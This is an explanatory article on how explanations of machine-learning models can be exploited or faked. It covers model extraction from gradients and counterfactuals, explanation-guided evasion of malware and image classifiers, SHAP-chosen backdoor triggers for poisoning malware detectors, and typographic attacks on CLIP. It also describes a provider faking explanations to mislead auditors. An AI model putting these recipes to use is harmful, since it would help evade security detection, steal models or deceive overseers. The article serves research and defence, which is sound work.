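# How explanations of AI models can be exploited and faked

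## What explanations contain and who might attack them

An explanation of an AI model is any output, beyond the prediction itself, meant to show why the model behaved as it did. A bank that refuses a loan may list the factors that counted against the applicant. A hospital's image classifier may lay a heat map over a scan to mark the region behind a diagnosis, and a language model may write step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The field of explainable AI (XAI) builds tools that produce these explanations, because a modern model can have millions of interacting parameters and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from them.

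Developers want explanations to find faults. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, retells the case of an image classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list three needs of people affected by a decision: to understand it, to contest it, and to learn what to change before trying again. They also note that companies hold back because an explanation might give away trade secrets, expose other people's data or help applicants game the system. Researchers have since built working attacks that do each of these things. The company that supplies the explanation is also a potential threat, because it may have something to hide.

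Regulation still pushes companies to release explanations. In *A View on Vulnerabilites*, Pachl, Langer and colleagues list the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act among the reasons companies adopt explanation tools, although Wachter and colleagues argue that the GDPR contains no binding right to an explanation.

Research on attacking explanations grew out of earlier work on stealing models and on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a classifier. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) traces model stealing to Lowd and Meek, who showed in 2005 that yes/no answers suffice to approximate a linear classifier, and to Tramèr and colleagues, who in 2016 extended such attacks to other kinds of model behind online prediction services. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli,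 Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) then used explanations instead of plain answers and needed far fewer queries. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) credits Ghorbani and colleagues with the first adversarial attack on explanations. They changed an image slightly, which drastically altered the explanation but not the predicted class. In 2019 Aïvodji and colleagues published on fairwashing, the use of explanations to make an unfair model look fair. The literature is still small. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations to copy models or expose private data, found 25 studies that met its criteria, mostly on tables and images and hardly any on text.

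### A prediction service and its explanations

A prediction service takes an input x, runs it through a model f, and returns an output o(x). That output may be a bare label ("refused") or a numerical score. Oksuz and colleagues write an explanation as a further output:

e(x) = φ(f, x; R)

The symbol φ stands for the explanation method, and R stands for anything else the method uses, such as reference records, training examples, the model's gradients, or a program that searches for alternative inputs.

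R is easy to overlook, but explanations depend heavily on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every feature attribution (a score for each input feature that measures how much it contributed to one prediction) relies on assumptions. Somebody has to decide what an applicant is compared with and what it means for a feature to be "absent", and different decisions give different scores. The paper cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both methods put the features in the same order.

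### One loan model and its explanations

Suppose a lender scores applicants on income and debt, both in tens of thousands of pounds, and on years in the current job:

s = 0.5·income + 0.3·years − 0.8·debt − 0.2

The lender approves when s is at least 0. An applicant with income 3, 2 years in the job and debt 4 scores 1.5 + 0.6 − 3.2 − 0.2 = −1.3, so the lender refuses. The average applicant scores 0.9. The model is tiny, but its linear form is realistic. Otto and colleagues note that banking rules favour linear models because people can document and explain them.

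| | Applicant | Average applicant | Gradient | Shapley value | Nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3.66 |
| Years | 2 | 5 | 0.3 | −0.9 | 2.40 |
| Debt | 4 | 3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 2.94 |
| Score | −1.3 | 0.9 | | | 0 |

The gradient measures how fast the score changes when each input changes a little. For this lender it is (0.5, 0.3, −0.8), which is the list of weights and is the same for every applicant. Anyone who sees one gradient of a linear model therefore knows the whole model except its constant. In a neural network the gradient changes from input to input, so each one describes the model's behavior only near that input. A saliency map shows the gradient as a heat map over an image. Raw maps tend to be noisy, and Noppel describes a common remedy, SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of about 50 slightly altered copies of the image.

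*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. The calculation starts from a base value, the model's average prediction. It then fills in the applicant's features one at a time, records how far each one moves the expected prediction, and averages each feature's effect over every possible order. For a linear model with independent features, the order makes no difference, and each feature's share is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. In this example, the base value is 0.9. The applicant's income lowers the score to 0.4, the years lower it to −0.5, and the debt lowers it to −1.3, so the shares are (−0.5, −0.9, −0.8).

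Debt matters most for this applicant according to the gradient, but the short time in the job matters most according to the Shapley values. Neither is wrong, since the gradient measures sensitivity and the Shapley values measure the gap to an average person. If R is changed from the average record to an all-zero one, the base becomes −0.2 and the shares become (1.5, 0.6, −3.2). Income and job now count in the applicant's favour and debt alone explains the refusal, although the model is the same. Shapley values also reveal some of the applicant's own data, which this lender's gradient does not. For example, an income share of −0.5 with a weight of 0.5 means that the applicant's income is exactly one unit below average.

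LIME needs no view of the model's interior. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented it as a way to explain any classifier by fitting a simple model around one prediction. Noppel sets out the procedure for an image in four steps:

1. Cut the image into segments.
2. Make many copies with some of the segments greyed out.
3. Ask the classifier for its class probability on each copy, about 2,000 queries by default.
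4. Fit a simple model, usually linear, that predicts those probabilities from which segments were present.

The fitted weights are the explanation. Copies close to the original count for more in the fit, and a penalty limits the simple model's complexity. If the lender ran LIME on small changes to the raw loan features, with its own score as the target and no penalty, it would get the weights 0.5, 0.3 and −0.8, because the lender's model is already linear. For a curved model, the fit is accurate only near the chosen input.

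A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a refused applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 rather than £30,000 would have brought approval. Otto and colleagues define the nearest counterfactual for a yes/no classifier as the point x′ that minimises the distance ‖x′ − x‖ among all points on the other side of the decision. With ordinary straight-line distance, the shortest way to the boundary runs along the weights:

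x′ = (3, 2, 4) + (1.3 / 0.98) · (0.5, 0.3, −0.8) ≈ (3.66, 2.40, 2.94)

The 0.98 is the sum of the squared weights, so the applicant would need about £6,600 more income, some five months more in the job and £10,600 less debt. These three changes are in the same ratio as the weights, which is why a single counterfactual of this sort can reveal a linear model's entire decision rule, as Otto and colleagues prove. If the lender instead measures distance by adding up the absolute changes, the nearest counterfactual cuts debt alone, to 2.375, and the applicant learns only that no other feature weighs more than debt. Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactuals partly because they don't require disclosing a model's internal logic, but for a simple model a single counterfactual can reveal it. However, they left the distance measure open and wanted applicants to have several different counterfactuals.

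The explanations so far concern one decision, whereas a global surrogate is a second, simpler model that imitates the first over all inputs. A provider might publish one as a summary of how its system works. The measure of its quality is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two models agree. For example, the rule "approve if debt is at most 3" matches the lender's decision on both people in the table, but it approves an applicant with income 1, one year in the job and debt 2, whom the lender refuses with a score of −1.0. Fidelity therefore depends on which applicants somebody tests, so Noppel distinguishes local fidelity, around one input, from global fidelity.

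Some explanations are built on a model's internal features, which the loan model does not have. Grad-CAM, a widely used method for images, takes the activity maps from a late layer of a neural network and weights each map by how strongly it affects the chosen class. It then adds the maps up and stretches the result to the size of the image. In Noppel's demonstration on a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "labrador" marks the dog and the map for "tabby cat" marks the cat. For language models, researchers use sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Explanations built on internal features are the closest to the model's actual workings, and only someone with access to the model's internals can compute them.

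### Exploiting a true explanation, or faking one

Two quite different things can go wrong, and they have different victims.

In exploitation, the explanation is true and the attacker is one of its readers. The attacker might be a competitor who wants the model without paying to build it, a fraudster who wants to know what to change on a form, or someone curious about another person's records. Such an attacker usually needs only an ordinary customer account, and sometimes only a stolen report. The victim is either the provider, which loses its model or its protection against fraud, or a data subject. This may be someone whose record helped train the model, or the person affected by the decision the report explains. Pachl and colleagues regard these attacks as the more practical ones, because they require little prior knowledge and the explanation reduces the number of queries needed.

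In faking, the attacker is the provider, who gives a false or misleading explanation. The victim is the auditor who checks the model on behalf of a regulator, a court, a customer or the public. The people whom an unfair model treats badly are indirect victims. Noppel sorts attackers by what they can change: an input, the training data, the model, or the whole system. A dishonest provider controls the whole system, including the model, the explanation method, the reference data and the channel through which the auditor sees them. Baniecki and Biecek describe the typical result as an explanation that changes while the predictions stay roughly the same, so an auditor who compares only predictions will notice nothing.

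Suppose the lender secretly subtracts one point from the score of anyone from one neighbourhood, and our applicant lives there. The applicant's true score is −2.3. The lender can still send out the shares computed from the clean formula (−0.5, −0.9, −0.8), and they are consistent with the refusal. This doesn't work for an average applicant from the same neighbourhood, whom the lender refuses with a score of −0.1, because the clean formula gives 0.9 and approval. To lie consistently, a provider therefore needs an innocent-looking model that agrees with the model it actually uses on nearly every decision, and training a surrogate for fidelity is one way to get it.

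Outsiders can fake explanations too, so the division isn't strict. Pachl and colleagues imagine an outsider who alters a CT scan so that the diagnosis stays the same but the highlighted region moves, which could lead a radiologist to biopsy the wrong place. Most published attacks of this type assume that the attacker knows the model's weights, so only insiders and people with a copy of the model could carry them out.

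The remedies for exploitation and faking conflict. Coarser, rarer or noisier explanations are harder to exploit, but they also give an auditor less to check. A provider with something to hide can truthfully cite the risk of exploitation as its reason for showing the auditor very little.

### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Exploitation often continues after the explanation feature is turned off, because attackers have other sources. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five, shown here with the loan model.

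| Path | How the attacker gets the explanation | In the loan case | Does it survive if the lender stops sending explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-released | Sends a query, and the service returns the explanation | A fake applicant asks for a counterfactual | No |
| Attacker-derived | Works it out from the predictions | A rival runs LIME on the lender's scores | Yes |
| Secondary disclosure | Obtains a report made for somebody else | A thief finds the applicant's letter with its Shapley values | Yes, for letters already sent |
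| Privileged access | Uses quantities from training or debugging | An employee measures how much each past borrower shaped the model | Yes |
| Released global artifact | Downloads a published surrogate | Anyone reads the lender's summary rules | Yes, for rules already published |

Explanations that attackers derive themselves are the hardest to block. Suppose the lender returns only the numerical score. A rival submits (3, 2, 4) and receives −1.3, then raises each feature by one in turn and receives −0.8, −1.0 and −2.1. Subtracting −1.3 from each of these gives 0.5, 0.3 and −0.8, so the rival has used four queries to recover the gradient that the lender meant to withhold.

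Each path needs its own protection. Query limits slow down a fake applicant but don't stop someone from stealing a letter, so letters need the same safeguards as any sensitive personal file. A published surrogate can't be withdrawn, so the lender has to test it for leaks before release.

### Why "black-box" is too coarse a label

Security researchers usually call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the model's parameters and black-box if the attacker can only send queries. Oksuz and colleagues object that "black-box" covers services that disclose very different amounts. One returns only a predicted label, another adds a counterfactual, and a third returns the full gradient. All three count as black boxes because they hide their parameters, but the third reveals the loan model's weights in its first reply. Calling that service white-box would also be wrong, because outsiders have no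 direct access to the parameters. A description of an attack therefore has to state separately what the attacker knows about the model and what the service discloses.

The term "black box" has two other uses in the same literature. Wachter and colleagues use it for a system whose internal logic people cannot see. Noppel applies it to explanation methods, so LIME is a black-box method because it works by queries alone. All three senses can apply at once, since a method that only queries a model can reveal a great deal about its hidden logic to an attacker who cannot see inside it.

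Oksuz and colleagues recommend that researchers specify the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge of the model, the form of the prediction, the way the attacker obtains the explanation, any side data, and the number of queries. They also distinguish the caller, the data subject, and the adversary. Our applicant is both the caller and the data subject when requesting an explanation. If a thief reads the letter, the adversary is neither, so checking callers' identities offers no protection.

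### Marginal leakage

An attack that uses explanations and succeeds does not show that the explanations did the damage. The same attacker might have managed without them. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define the marginal leakage of an explanation as a difference:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M is any measure of how well the attack A succeeds, and higher values are better for the attacker. In both terms, the attacker has the predictions o, background knowledge K and a budget of Q queries, but only in the first term does the attacker also have the explanation e. If M measures error instead, the sign flips.

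In the loan model, the marginal leakage from the same explanation depends on what else the lender returns and how many queries it allows. Let M be the share of the model's four numbers (three weights and a constant) that an attacker recovers, and suppose the attacker knows that the model is linear. If the lender returns only "refused" and allows one query, the attacker recovers none of the numbers. If the lender also returns a gradient, the attacker recovers the three weights, so the marginal leakage is 0.75. If the lender returns numerical scores and allows four queries, the attacker recovers all four numbers with or without the gradient, so the marginal leakage is zero.

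Few experiments isolate this difference. Many compare a new attack that uses explanations with an old one that does not, but also change the search procedure or the number of queries. Oksuz and colleagues point to an attack by Liu and colleagues that infers whether a given record was in the training data. A version of it that used no explanations also beat older attacks by a wide margin, so the explanations account for only part of the improvement. Queries are also hard to count, because one request for a LIME explanation can trigger some 2,000 evaluations inside the service, and the attacker receives a summary of them all from a single query.

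## Using explanations to craft inputs that fool a classifier

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, give a standard definition of adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool a classifier. If a model f correctly classifies x as y, then x + δ is an adversarial example when f(x + δ) ≠ y and the size of the change, ‖δ‖, is below some limit ε. The change must also preserve what the input is, so an altered photograph of a cat must still look like a cat to a person, and altered malware must still work as malware.

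A loan applicant who is told that a debt counted against them can create an adversarial example by understating that debt on the form. This changes the model's input but not the applicant's ability to repay. An applicant who pays off the debt is using the explanation as intended, although the model receives the same numbers in both cases.

### The gradient as a direction of attack

A gradient also shows which small changes to an input would move the score fastest. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues built a one-step attack on this fact, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

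x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from the correct label y, and θ are the model's parameters. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel, keeps only its sign, and moves each pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. A maxout network, which is a type of neural network, misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

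A saliency map usually shows the gradient of a class score, not of the loss. For a model with one score and two classes, this makes little difference, because the loss gradient is the score gradient multiplied by a number. With many classes, the loss gradient combines the gradients of all the class scores, so a map for one class gives only part of it.

In the loan model, the weights are 0.5 for income, 0.3 for years in the job and −0.8 for debt, and the refused applicant needs another 1.3 points. A sign step of size ε raises the score by (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.8)ε = 1.6ε, so ε must be about 0.81. The applicant would claim £8,100 more income, ten more months in the job and £8,100 less debt. Images have far more inputs, so each one can change by less. With 1,000 pixels and an average weight of 0.5, changing each pixel by only 0.01 moves the score by 5.

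An applicant who prefers to tell only one lie would divide 1.3 by each weight to find how far that feature alone would have to change. Income would have to rise by £26,000, or time in the job by four years and four months, but debt would only have to fall by £16,250, so the applicant would misreport debt. The applicant's Shapley values would have been a worse guide, since they rank the short time in the job first. However, if the lender checks debts but not job history, the applicant would lie about time in the job instead.

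Goodfellow and colleagues thought that such a crude step works because neural networks are "too linear", but this explanation looks wrong. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it and found that networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Because a network's gradient changes along the way, later versions of the attack take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

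### Changing only the features that matter

Malware authors can't nudge every feature of a program without breaking it, so they have more use for an explanation that narrows down the choice. Attribution-guided evasion has three steps:

1. Run LIME or SHAP on the input and rank the features by how strongly they support the correct label.
2. Change the highest-ranked features that can change without spoiling the input.
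3. Query the classifier again, and repeat until the label flips.

Amich and Eshete tested a simple form of this in 2021. Their attacker knew which features the classifier used but not the model itself, and computed the explanations from its outputs. The first attack changed features step by step without guidance, or added random noise to the background of an image. The second made the same kinds of changes, but only to features that LIME or SHAP marked as supporting the correct label, whatever their rank. They ran both attacks on eight models, using data from CuckooTrace, which records what 40,000 Windows programs did when run; EMBER, which describes about a million Windows programs by features of the file; and MNIST, which contains handwritten digits.

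| Data | Model | Accuracy before attack | After unguided attack | After guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace | Neural network | 96% | 6.05% | 0% |
| CuckooTrace | Logistic regression | 95% | 21.75% | 0% |
| CuckooTrace | Random forest | 96% | 18.61% | 0% |
| CuckooTrace | Decision tree | 96% | 7.8% | 1.41% |
| CuckooTrace | Extra trees | 96% | 16.27% | 0% |
| EMBER | Boosted trees | 97.3% | 56.06% | 27.16% |
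| EMBER | Neural network | 93% | 12.08% | 11.7% |
| MNIST | Neural network | 99.4% | 33.1% | 24.67% |

Guiding the attack with explanations lowered accuracy by a further 13.4 percentage points on average, with gains ranging from 0.4 to 28.9 points. The gain came mostly from avoiding counterproductive changes, since about 36% of the unguided changes had pushed the model towards the correct answer. This evidence is modest because Amich and Eshete chose the unguided attack partly for convenience. They showed that explanations beat a simple search, but did not test them against a good attack. They also changed only lists of features and did not build working malware.

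Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, compared SHAP with gradients directly. Their attacker has full access to an image classifier and computes a SHAP value φ for every pixel. They noticed that very dark and very bright pixels tend to have the most influence, while mid-range pixels have little. With brightness x running from 0 to 1, their attack changes only pixels whose |φ| exceeds a threshold:

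x′ = x − ε·|φ| if x ≥ 1 − h

x′ = x + ε·|φ| if x ≤ h

They recommend an h between 0.2 and 0.3. Unlike the sign method, this method leaves unimportant pixels alone and changes influential ones more. Mollard and colleagues describe the method as weakening the pixels that support the correct class and strengthening those that oppose it. However, their formula does not use the sign of φ and moves both kinds of pixel towards the middle of the range.

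The SHAP attack caused more errors than the gradient attack on animal faces (73% against 52%), handwritten digits (60% against 34%) and human faces (98% against 69%). The gradient attack caused more errors on cat and dog photographs (98% against 89%). That test used a network with more than 66 million parameters, while the other three used networks with fewer than half a million each. Mollard and colleagues attribute their SHAP attack's advantage to gradients that become uninformative in some networks. But they matched the strength of the two attacks by eye, so a slightly larger change to the image could account for some of the difference.

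### Planting a backdoor in a malware detector

Explanations can also guide an attack on the training data. Security companies train malware detectors on files that anyone can submit to shared threat feeds, where existing antivirus engines supply the labels. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) exploited this to plant a backdoor in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. The attacker adds a trigger, a combination of feature values, to harmless programs and submits them. The engines correctly label them harmless, and a detector trained on them learns to associate the trigger with safe software. The attacker then adds the same trigger to malware so that the detector will classify it as safe.

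The attacker uses SHAP to choose the trigger. In one version, the attacker adds up the absolute SHAP values of each feature over many files, takes the features with the largest totals, and gives them common values that don't point strongly to either class. In a stealthier version, the attacker starts with the feature and value that point most strongly to harmless software, discards all files without that value, and repeats the search among the rest. The resulting combination already occurs in real harmless programs.

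On EMBER, Severi and colleagues poisoned 6,000 of 600,000 training files and used a trigger of 8 features out of 2,351. A detector built from boosted trees then caught less than 3% of the triggered malware, all of which a clean detector had recognised. The poisoned detector's accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem. Fooling a neural network took a larger trigger, and even with 32 features the network still caught about 5% of the triggered malware.

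Those figures assume that the attacker can set any feature. Severi and colleagues wrote a tool that edits real Windows programs and found that it could safely control only 17 features. With this limit, and with SHAP values computed only from queries, the attack was much weaker than the headline result, but more than half of the triggered malware still evaded the boosted-tree detector, which caught 44.62%. Of the malware files that the tool managed to alter, 61–66% kept their malicious function.

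Defenders can also use feature importance. Severi and colleagues reduced the data to the 32 most important features and ran an anomaly detector on them. It removed all 6,000 files poisoned by the first version of the attack, but also more than 11,000 clean ones. In the boosted-tree experiment, it found only 204 of the files poisoned by the stealthier version. But that version, with 17 features, did less harm, and the poisoned malware classifier still caught 83% of the malware carrying the trigger.

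### Attacks found by reading internal features

Some attacks start when a person inspects a model's internal features and notices a mistake. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, ran a million photographs through an image classifier, grouped similar patterns of internal activity, and drew a picture of what each group represented. When they compared the groups that contributed to the labels "grey whale" and "great white shark", they saw that one of the shark features looked like a baseball. The network was apparently using the same detector for a baseball's red stitching and a shark's teeth and pink mouth.

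Carter and colleagues used their activation atlas to find image patches that would fool a classifier. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the classifier's answer changed to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball". The atlas also suggested that adding noodles would make the classifier label a frying pan a wok, but this worked less well. They then tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each and changed the answer to the intended class in about two images out of five. The rate rose to about one in two when they could pick the best corner and size for the patch. They acknowledge that patches designed by optimisation work far better, but the atlas was useful because it revealed a weakness that people could understand and exploit without further computation.

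In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found a simpler attack on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Many of CLIP's neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", so writing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. Handwritten labels on real objects often fool CLIP too.

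The full results in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also show how each attack was found, which helps in judging how much interpretability contributed. The researchers found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking through neurons, and "shark", "pizza" and several others by trying short class names. On 1,000 images, "trash" produced the answer "waste container" 95.4% of the time, "shark" produced "great white shark" 62.2% of the time, "meow" produced "Siamese cat" 46.5% of the time, and the dollar signs worked 36.4% of the time. Each text changed 7–8% of the pixels. Looking through neurons produced the best of these four attacks and also the two worst. Once people know that CLIP responds to text in images, they can guess good labels without access to its neurons.

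Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt automated the search in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024). They traced each neuron's effect on CLIP's output and described it with a short list of words. Many neurons represented unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. The researchers then mass-produced adversarial images with recognisable content by generating images of concepts that share neurons with the incorrect class they wanted CLIP to predict. The method needs the model's weights, which OpenAI had released for several versions of CLIP. Researchers have also used interpretability to help design attacks on language models.

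Written labels can still mislead current vision-language models. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) built SCAM, a benchmark of photographs of real objects with misleading notes, the same photographs with the text removed, and versions with digital text added. The misleading text significantly shifted the models' predictions.

### How much the explanation helps an attacker

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute gradients directly, so a published saliency map helps little. SHAP may identify better pixels to change in some networks, but Mollard and colleagues' results are too mixed to show a general advantage. The sign method is also far from the strongest gradient attack.

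Attackers without the weights can also estimate the gradient if a service returns numerical scores, as the rival lender did with four queries. Some attacks need only the labels. *When DNNs go wrong* (2017) describes an attack by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues on classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They sent synthetic inputs to each service, trained a substitute model on the labels it returned, and crafted adversarial images against the substitute. These images often fooled the original classifier too.

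The released explanation therefore mainly reduces the number of queries a cheat needs. In the loan example, a cheat who sees only "approved" or "refused" could find the debt threshold to within £100 by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about nine fake applications. A counterfactual that changes debt alone reveals the threshold at once. This reduction matters a lot if the lender investigates anyone who applies three times, but hardly at all if it allows unlimited automated queries.

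Withholding explanations would not have stopped most of the attacks above, because the attackers computed their own. Internal features are a partial exception, because people used them to find weaknesses that nobody had thought to look for. Some of the resulting attacks then worked without any technical access.

### Detecting adversarial inputs with SHAP

Defenders can use the same tools. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) reasoned in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* that an altered image may look normal while the explanation of its classification looks odd. They computed SHAP values for the neurons in the layer just before a classifier's output. For a network with 64 such neurons and ten classes, this gives a signature of 640 numbers per image. An altered picture of a car that the network classified as a cat had a signature containing parts of the usual patterns for both cars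 and cats.

Fidel and colleagues trained a second network to separate normal signatures from adversarial ones. Its AUC was about 0.97 on two image datasets, meaning it ranked a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random normal one about 97% of the time. The AUC was nearly the same for attack types they had left out of the training data. Even so, at the 5% false-alarm rate they considered, a service that receives a million normal images would flag 50,000 of them.

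They left an important test for future work, in which an attacker knows about the detector and designs images to pass it. SHAP calculations make this harder because the attacker can't simply follow a gradient through them, but many earlier detectors failed against attackers who adapted. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) describes attacks that make a classifier err while preserving the original explanation, whereas better-known attacks change the explanation but not the prediction. The attacks in *EnsembleSHAP* target explanations of the input and might not fool a detector that examines a later layer, but they undermine the assumption that a wrong answer will come with a strange explanation. A more specific defence may be enough against written labels. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) used knowledge of CLIP's internals to improve its robustness to them by up to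 22.06%.

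## Copying a model from its explanations

In model extraction, an attacker builds a working copy of a model from its outputs. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, distinguish two motives. Some attackers want to use the model without paying, so they want a copy that does the job as accurately as the original. Others are planning a further attack and want fidelity, meaning that the copy gives the same answers as the original, including its mistakes. They can then use the copy to look for adversarial examples without the provider noticing.

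Providers often charge for each query and watch for odd traffic, so an attacker also wants to send as few queries as possible.

### Solving for the loan model

One gradient of the loan model reveals its weights, (0.5, 0.3, −0.8), and the score that comes with it reveals the constant. The refused applicant has income 3, two years in the job and debt 4, so the weighted features add up to −1.1. The score is −1.3, so the constant is −0.2. The rival can copy the entire model with one query, instead of the four needed with scores alone.

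Milli and colleagues point out that returning a probability instead of a raw score doesn't prevent this copying. A logistic model turns the score s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is 0.214 for this applicant. The gradient of p is the list of weights multiplied by p(1 − p). The rival receives (0.084, 0.050, −0.135), divides by 0.214 × 0.786 = 0.168, and recovers the weights.

A lender that returns only decisions and counterfactuals gives away nearly as much. The changes in the refused applicant's counterfactual, (0.66, 0.40, −1.06), are in the same ratio as the weights. The counterfactual itself, (3.66, 2.40, 2.94), lies exactly on the boundary between refusal and approval, so the rival uses it to find the threshold:

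0.66 · 3.66 + 0.40 · 2.40 − 1.06 · 2.94 ≈ 0.26

The copied rule is to approve anyone for whom 0.66·income + 0.40·years − 1.06·debt is at least 0.26. These are the lender's numbers multiplied by about 1.33, so both rules make the same decisions, apart from rounding. The rival can predict who will get a loan but can't reproduce the lender's scores.

The rival needs to know how the lender measures distance to do this calculation. If the lender treats £10,000 of debt as a bigger change than £10,000 of income, the counterfactual will rely more on changing income, and the rival has to correct for that first.

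### Finding the hidden units of a neural network

A neural network has no single gradient to steal, but in a simple network the gradient changes only in certain places, and each change reveals a part of the network. Milli and colleagues studied networks with d inputs and one layer of h hidden units:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ · max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, Aᵢ·x, and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a unit is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and the network is called two-layer because it has two sets of weights. At any input, the gradient is the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the active units. It stays constant until a unit switches on or off, then jumps by plus or minus that unit's wᵢAᵢ.

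For example, the gradient of the network f(x) = 2·max(x₁, 0) − 3·max(x₂, 0) changes twice along the straight line from (−1, −2) to (2, 1). It starts at (0, 0), becomes (2, 0) when x₁ turns positive, and becomes (2, −3) when x₂ does. The jumps are (2, 0) and (0, −3), one for each hidden unit.

The attack finds these jumps by repeated halving:

1. Pick a random line through the space of inputs.
2. Request the gradient at both ends and in the middle of a long stretch of it. Keep a half whose two ends have different gradients, and repeat until the ends are so close together that only one unit can have switched between them.
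3. Subtract one gradient from the other to get that unit's wᵢAᵢ, up to its sign.
4. Continue along the line until all h units are known.
5. Request the output at 2h more points and solve a system of linear equations, which settles the signs.

For a network with d inputs and h hidden units, the number of gradient queries grows as O(h log h) and does not depend on d. An attacker who sees only outputs needs at least on the order of dh queries (Ω(dh)), because the network has dh + h parameters and each output gives one number, while each gradient gives d. For a small image of 28 × 28 pixels, d is 784. The proof covers only two-layer networks and assumes that no hidden unit's weights are a linear combination of the other units' weights, so h can't exceed d.

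For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method without a guarantee, training a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original. With a small image network for MNIST digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 queries without them. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, copying the same kind of network took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. When the attacker used random noise instead of real images, 10 queries with gradients gave a copy of the MNIST network with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 queries without gradients gave one with 71%.

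The savings were smaller for larger networks. Gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold for VGG11 and ResNet-18, two standard image classifiers, and hardly helped when the researchers used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11. The comparison also counts a gradient as one query, although each gradient for an MNIST image contains at least 784 numbers.

### Copying a model without any data

Random noise works poorly as input for copying models on harder tasks, and an attacker may have no realistic inputs, for example if the model diagnoses a rare disease. In a data-free attack, the attacker trains a second network, called a generator, to invent inputs on which the copy and the original disagree. The attacker then trains the copy to agree with the original on those inputs, and repeats both steps many times.

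To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how each pixel affects the disagreement L. If f is the original and f̂ the copy, the chain rule gives:

∇ₓL = ∇ₓf · ∂L/∂f + ∇ₓf̂ · ∂L/∂f̂

The attacker can compute everything here except ∇ₓf, the original model's gradient. Earlier attacks estimated the missing information by changing each input slightly and querying the model again. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) takes ∇ₓf from the explanation, assuming the service explains its predictions with raw gradients.

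Oksuz and colleagues report that MEGEX reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2.5 million queries, while an earlier attack without explanations needed 20 million. The 2021 version of the paper has slightly different figures, with 92.3% accuracy for MEGEX and 80.6% for the earlier attack after 20 million queries. The original classifier had 95.5% accuracy.

The real advantage is probably smaller than eightfold. The inventors of the earlier attack reported 88.1% for it, so Miura and colleagues compared their method with a weak version. They also restarted any run that was still below 40% accuracy after 10 million queries, and a real attacker would have to count the queries used in those failed runs. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, gradients made no difference. Even 2.5 million queries take 29 days at one per second, which gives a provider plenty of time to notice.

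### Training a copy on counterfactuals

Counterfactual attacks need far fewer queries, at least for the tables of personal data that lenders and employers use. In the attack by Aïvodji and colleagues, the attacker submits a batch of records, receives a decision and a counterfactual for each, and trains a neural network on the records and counterfactuals together. A thousand queries therefore yield 2,000 labelled examples, half on each side of the decision.

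They tested this on Adult, a set of US census records in which the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. The fidelity of the copy depended on how much the attacker knew about the people in the training data:

| What the attacker knows | Fidelity after 100 queries | Fidelity after 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Has similar real records | 89% | 94–95% |
| Knows how common each value of each feature is | 86% | About 93% |
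| Knows nothing and picks values at random | 82% | 84–86% |

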